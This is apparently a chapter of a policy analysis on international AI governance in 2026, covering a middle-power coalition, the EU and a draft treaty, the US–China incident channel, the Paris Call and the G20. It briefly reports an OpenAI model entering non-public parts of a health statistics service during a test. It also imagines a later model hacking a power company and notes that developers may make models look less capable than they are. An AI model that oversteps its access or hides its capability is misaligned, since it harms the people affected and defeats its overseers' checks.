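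The population condition, a fifth of the world or nearly 1.7 billion people, is harder to meet than it sounds. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* (Emerson, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists the rich democracies other than the United States as possible members of a broader coalition. It gives their population as 1.6 billion, but the figures in its table add up to about 1.1 billion. The EU, Japan and Britain could meet the economic condition by themselves, but they have only about 8% of the world's people. The coalition would need India or several other large developing countries. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, so it would have something to lose by joining.

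### How much leverage they have

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew wide attention to the idea of middle-power cooperation with a speech at Davos in January 2026. He argued that such countries could work together as the world order broke down. In March he told Australia's parliament that AI was one of five areas where they could do so, with different groups of countries for different subjects. Emerson points out that Carney did not explain at Davos how this would work in practice. Carney also did not call for stopping superintelligence in that speech, so the applause shows a wish for independence from the great powers, not support for an embargo.

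The strongest asset is chip equipment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, specialised materials and high-bandwidth memory among the goods that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry. If they all stopped supplying these, the United States would struggle to make new advanced chips, but it would keep its existing ones, which last for several years. An embargo would therefore do little to slow the AI race unless the race had years left to run. China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so the embargo would hurt the United States more, and Washington would probably see it as help for Beijing.

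Markets offer broader leverage. According to Emerson, the EU and the 12 members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Britain, account for 30% of world trade and more than half of American trade. Emerson thinks even discussing joint retaliation could discourage aggressive policies. Public authorities in the EU also spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services and could buy their AI from non-American suppliers. But American technology is hard to replace. Japan's main project to build AI for robots plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so a break with American suppliers could stop it.

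Talent gives governments the least leverage, even though frontier research depends on a small number of people. A democracy can train researchers and offer them good jobs, but it cannot easily order those who have moved to California to come home. MIRI's rules against helping a forbidden project would make the work itself a crime, but would need support from courts in many countries.

Brookings expects that even a mild attempt at independence by a group of middle powers could lead Washington to threaten restrictions on advanced chips and cloud services, or to use its security alliances to discourage members. American export rules also cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington's draft warning to partners that join rival groupings refers to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so it could also apply to a group of middle powers.

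A superpower can put this pressure on one country at a time. After Australia called for an investigation into the origins of COVID-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other products in 2020 and 2021. SLDinfo's *Testing Middle Power Theory* (2026) describes real damage to jobs and industries, although Australia found other buyers for some of the goods. A country that helped to cut off a superpower's chip supply should expect much harsher retaliation, since Australia had only asked for an inquiry.

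A critic raised this objection to the middle-power proposal, and a co-author called it a good point that the first version had not addressed. The co-author suggested very heavy penalties for members that left, and said it was more important for members to believe deeply that superintelligence threatened their survival, because a government convinced of that would be hard to bribe or frighten. The second answer is better, but it makes the plan depend on a conviction that few governments have shown. The penalties could also make countries afraid to join.

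Brookings advises middle powers against using their position in the supply chain as a weapon at all, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends that they pool research, computing power and public purchasing so that they have alternatives. This is sensible advice for a country afraid of dependence, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so a government that expected a catastrophe within a few years would find it insufficient.

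By the proposal's own account, timing is critical. A superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory. Trade pressure would therefore work best while leaders still thought superintelligence was distant, but middle powers would then have the least reason to risk applying it.

### Could a bloc join as one party?

MIRI's draft is open to "States" and has no clause that would let the EU join. Governments could add one, but a treaty covering both commercial and military AI training would probably need the EU and its member states to sign together. The EU's internal rules would make some of the treaty's tasks easier and others harder.

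| Task | Who decides in the EU | Effect on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Checking companies' models | The AI Office | Helps: one experienced body instead of 27 |
| Answering economic pressure on a member | A qualified majority of governments | Helps: one frightened government cannot stop a response |
| Imposing sanctions | All governments, unanimously | Hinders: one government can block them |
| Licensing exports of chip equipment | Each government for its own companies | Hinders: the Dutch government's decision matters most |
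| Agreeing the long-term budget | All governments, unanimously | Hinders: shared computing projects could stall |

The EU would partly solve the problem of pressure on single countries. A threat against Estonia's exports is a threat against the EU's common trade policy, and since 2023 the EU has had a law that allows it to retaliate against economic coercion. But the middle-power proposal needs sanctions that follow automatically when somebody crosses a red line, and the United States or China could block the EU's share of these sanctions by winning over just one of its 27 governments. The EU could avoid this by agreeing to the whole series of penalties in advance, while all its members were still willing.

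The EU would also have difficulty acting quickly enough. Under MIRI's draft, a party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the EU won a seat on the Executive Council, which the draft leaves open for parties with special influence over AI, its member states would need to let an official vote on inspections without consulting every national government. Disagreements have slowed the EU on smaller decisions. Brookings notes that France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, which required only a declaration.

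Still, a seat for the EU would matter a lot to its smaller members. Malta, for example, would otherwise be one of many states bound by amendments they could not vote on. Through the EU, it would at least have a say in the position of a council member with a veto.

The African Union and ASEAN could not join in the same way, because neither controls its members' trade or export licences. Their members would have to sign individually. African countries might still have more influence than usual over the middle-power agreement, which would take effect only once its signatories had a fifth of the world's population. African countries have about 1.5 billion people, close to that threshold, and the rich democracies could not easily reach it without either them or India. African countries could therefore ask for computing power and training in return for signing.

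## September to December 2026: the US–China channel and the Paris Call

Nearly every plan to limit frontier AI needs the consent of the United States and China, which have held few direct talks on the subject. When their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

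The Lima statement included no way to verify compliance, and it covered only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret the radar data or recommend a response, and a leader with only a few minutes to decide might have little else to rely on. It is also unclear how far Donald Trump's government stands by the statement, since the United States voted in December 2025 against the UN General Assembly's resolution on human control over nuclear command systems.

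Talks returned to the agenda in May 2026, when Trump made a state visit to Beijing. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This was an easy place to start because neither side has to give up anything to keep AI away from these groups.

### The Washington summit

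Xi spent three days in Washington in late September. In the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urges safeguards on AI and Trump resists curbs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports three results that bear on AI:

- a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November
- a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents
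- an agreement to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" means fake. China's foreign ministry nevertheless called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Using "super intelligence" for all AI could cause confusion in a negotiation, because researchers who want to ban superintelligence would still allow today's models. Under the broader meaning, a government that refuses any control over "superintelligence" would also be refusing limits on those models.

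Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to its rival.

### An alert with no agreed trigger

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have said very little about how it will work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

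In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials on both sides therefore knew roughly when they had to make contact. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the United States and China have no such criteria for AI, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

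Such a failure is easy to imagine after the accidents of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June one of its models had entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. Suppose the next model to do this breaks into a Chinese power company. The Chinese defenders might trace the intrusion to American servers, but they could not easily tell a runaway test from an operation by American intelligence. For the channel to help them, several things would have to happen within hours:

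1. The developer notices what its model has done.
2. It tells the US government.
3. An official decides that the incident is serious enough and contacts Beijing.
4. Beijing believes the explanation.

The last step is probably the hardest, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say it was an accident. A convincing alert would have to include technical details, such as the addresses the model was using and how to block it, which might reveal secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation could start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could hinder even that.

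A working channel would still be worth having. It could prevent a war that neither side wanted, and repeated honest alerts would give each government evidence about the other's failures, which is useful in a stag hunt. But each government would learn only what the other chose to report, so the channel could not detect a secret training run. It would also exclude other countries, so one in Australia's position would have to rely on its own arrangements with Washington or with the company.

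### Shenzhen, November 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

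Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told the other leaders there that AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He also rejected global regulation of AI, adding "we won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit of their own, that military AI decisions should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the key sentence and the Chinese account of the meeting.

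| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Its work | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing and human judgment | Risks and benefits |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Humans "always" involved in military decisions; no autonomy for "major military actions" | In the words Rediff quotes from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control" |

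The two accounts are compatible, but they do not describe the same agreement. The quoted Chinese words express a shared aim but no rule about weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and the US government had not yet published its own. The claim of a military agreement therefore rests mainly on an interview with one minister.

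Bessent's sentence is also vague. Its first half covers every military decision, but its second half rules out autonomy only for "major" actions, and it is unclear whether a single drone strike would count as major. A soldier who switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets is in some sense "involved" in the decision. This vagueness may be why the American government could make such a promise in Shenzhen while opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva the same week.

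Trump's two positions are more consistent than they appear. He objects to rules that other countries would help write and that would bind American companies, while the understanding with Xi involves one other government and covers only military activity. On that reading, Washington could accept further bilateral steps on crises and weapons, but not a limit on model training.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has taken place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue, and they may count the leaders' discussion as the November exchange.

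The future of the US–China channel depends heavily on trade. The United States had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce was due to run out in January. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance is a weak basis for an alert system, which is most useful when relations are bad.

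### The Paris Call

While the United States and China negotiated with each other, French president Emmanuel Macron convened a wider group. About 50 people met on 9 November, most of them by video, including heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. They produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

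The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three commitments.

| Commitment | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with non-sensitive results published in one format | The tests, any limit on risk and the starting date |
| Responsibility | Developers disclose known risks, support outside evaluation and build in ways to shut models down; governments recognise that the law must settle who is liable for large-scale damage | Outside evaluation only "where appropriate"; no rule on when to use the shutdown |
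| Information sharing | Timely reports of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents; confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether a new cooperation mechanism is needed at all |

The Paris Call is a much more serious text on safety than the New Delhi declaration. It names loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as risks. It also covers the period before a model's release, with developers promising that they would be able to shut a model down "during training and internal use". The accidents of 2026 happened at this stage, and it is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers it.

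The Paris Call provides for a shutdown mechanism but contains no promise to use it, and so has no equivalent of the promise to halt that companies made at Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power, and *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) adds that the Élysée's announcement contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. The signatories did agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this adds nothing in a country whose authorities have no such standards.

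According to ABC Color, the Élysée presented the declaration as the first to unite company commitments to a coordinated international response. The Seoul pledges had come two years earlier and went further on the central point. The Paris declaration was new in that political leaders and chief executives signed the same document.

### Who signed

The official lists of states differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

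The other three countries may have joined overnight, since the declaration was open to new endorsements. But the nine names on the Dutch list match France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so someone may have copied the list of participants by mistake. Stanciuc still counted six on the evening of 10 November. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, praised technical cooperation but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, which fits either explanation.

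Bessent took part in the November meeting, but the United States did not sign. Britain's position matters most here because, if the Dutch list is right, Britain has broken with Washington on a summit text about AI for the first time since Bletchley. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation.

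The lists of companies differ slightly too. Canada's list has ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI. Only five of the ten were among the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but not in Paris, and no Chinese company signed this time.

In the French and Dutch versions of the text, the participants call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version lacks the word "verification". Canada first published its page about an hour before the Élysée did, so the word may have been a late addition. Neither wording specifies who would verify what.

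The American refusal does not seem to be about the content of the Paris Call. Bessent hoped the dialogue with China would let the two countries compare ways of testing models and warn each other about serious incidents, and these goals are close to the first and third Paris commitments. Washington apparently prefers to do these things with one rival at a time because it can keep more control over what it shares. Governments outside the US–China dialogue have to rely on arrangements like the Paris Call. Because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, these governments could in principle get warnings directly from the companies.

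### Three EU members and no EU

Only three of the EU's 27 members, Finland, France and the Netherlands, signed the Paris Call. The EU itself did not sign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the list of participants included no official EU representative, despite the bloc's role in making common rules. The Élysée did not list Ireland's leader either, although Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU at the time.

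Neither the European Commission nor the Élysée appears to have explained this. Speed is a plausible reason, since the Commission needed more than two months of consultation with governments to approve the 2025 Paris statement. Macron may also have wanted a small meeting of leaders and chief executives. France does not always sign such texts. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign.

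EU law did not prevent any of this, because the Paris Call is only a declaration. The episode shows that EU members take a common position on AI only when EU law requires it or when they choose to wait for one another. France hosted both Paris meetings, but all 27 governments had approved a position only for the first.

The EU's absence also weakens the Paris Call. The signatories want common tests, incident reports and outside evaluation for frontier models. The AI Office, the only body in the EU that can legally require most of this from developers, was not part of the agreement. The wording also fits the EU badly, because it leaves the standards to "competent national authorities", while the AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models in France or Finland.

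Finland, France and the Netherlands could also find it hard to complete the work they have started. If the signatories turned their common framework into a treaty on commercial models, the EU would probably have to join in place of these three member states, and the Commission would negotiate the details of an arrangement it did not help to design.

The Paris Call shows the risk for a small EU state of relying on the bloc, because a coalition's host can invite some EU members and leave out the rest. Norway, which has no vote on the AI Act, signed as an equal of France. Malta had no seat or representative and so had no part in writing the text, though it can still ask to endorse it.

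### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Three weeks after signing in Paris, two of the companies went further than the declaration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei also proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

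A delay by one company has little effect when others carry on. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is useful mainly as a signal to other companies and to lawmakers.

The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

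The disagreement matters to governments because a treaty would also need a way to measure models. The treaty drafts count the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Testing the finished model would measure the danger more directly, but inspectors would need access to the model, and a developer close to the limit would want it to look less capable than it was.

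A limit on pace would also affect the two leading countries differently from a limit on capability. If the United States is a year ahead, it keeps its lead when both countries slow down equally, but loses it when both must stop at the same level, because China catches up while American developers wait. Trump's complaint that China wants to stop American progress "because we're leading" is therefore a much better argument against a fixed ceiling than against a slower common pace. The complaint has no force for someone who thinks the next level is likely to cause a catastrophe, since a lead is then worth very little. OpenAI's rising limits fall between the two, because a developer with good safeguards could keep advancing.

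Neither company can create such a system alone. Governments would have to require the audits, apply the same rule to companies that did not volunteer, and find a way to include China.

### The G20 in Miami and Manchester

Burnham wants the G20 to take up that task. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his offer of Britain as an honest broker. He discussed the subject again before a committee of MPs on 30 November, after the AI Security Institute had written to him. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he reads out a passage in which the institute warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The institute considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human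 involvement.

Burnham hopes the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 will produce a "Manchester Compact". The G20 meets first in Miami in December 2026, where Trump will hand over the G20 presidency and expects to meet Xi for the fourth time that year. 10 Downing Street has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit.

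Burnham is unlikely to press the matter there. According to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he will probably begin with private talks, and few people know what form the compact will take. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

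The plan starts from a weaker position than Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis, to which Politico compares it. Brown's partners were already losing banks and jobs, and each had banks to regulate. Most G20 members have no frontier AI developer, and the United States, which has most of these developers, does not agree that there is an emergency. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The US government also gives its testing centre about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

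Britain has a good technical case to make, but little to bargain with, since Washington can interrupt its institute's access to new models.

The G20 would treat blocs differently from the Paris Call because the EU and the African Union are both full members. Malta and Togo would be represented through their blocs, while Norway would need an invitation. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a common text. Burnham could avoid a veto by collecting signatures only from willing governments, as Macron did, but this might leave out the countries where nearly all frontier AI is built.
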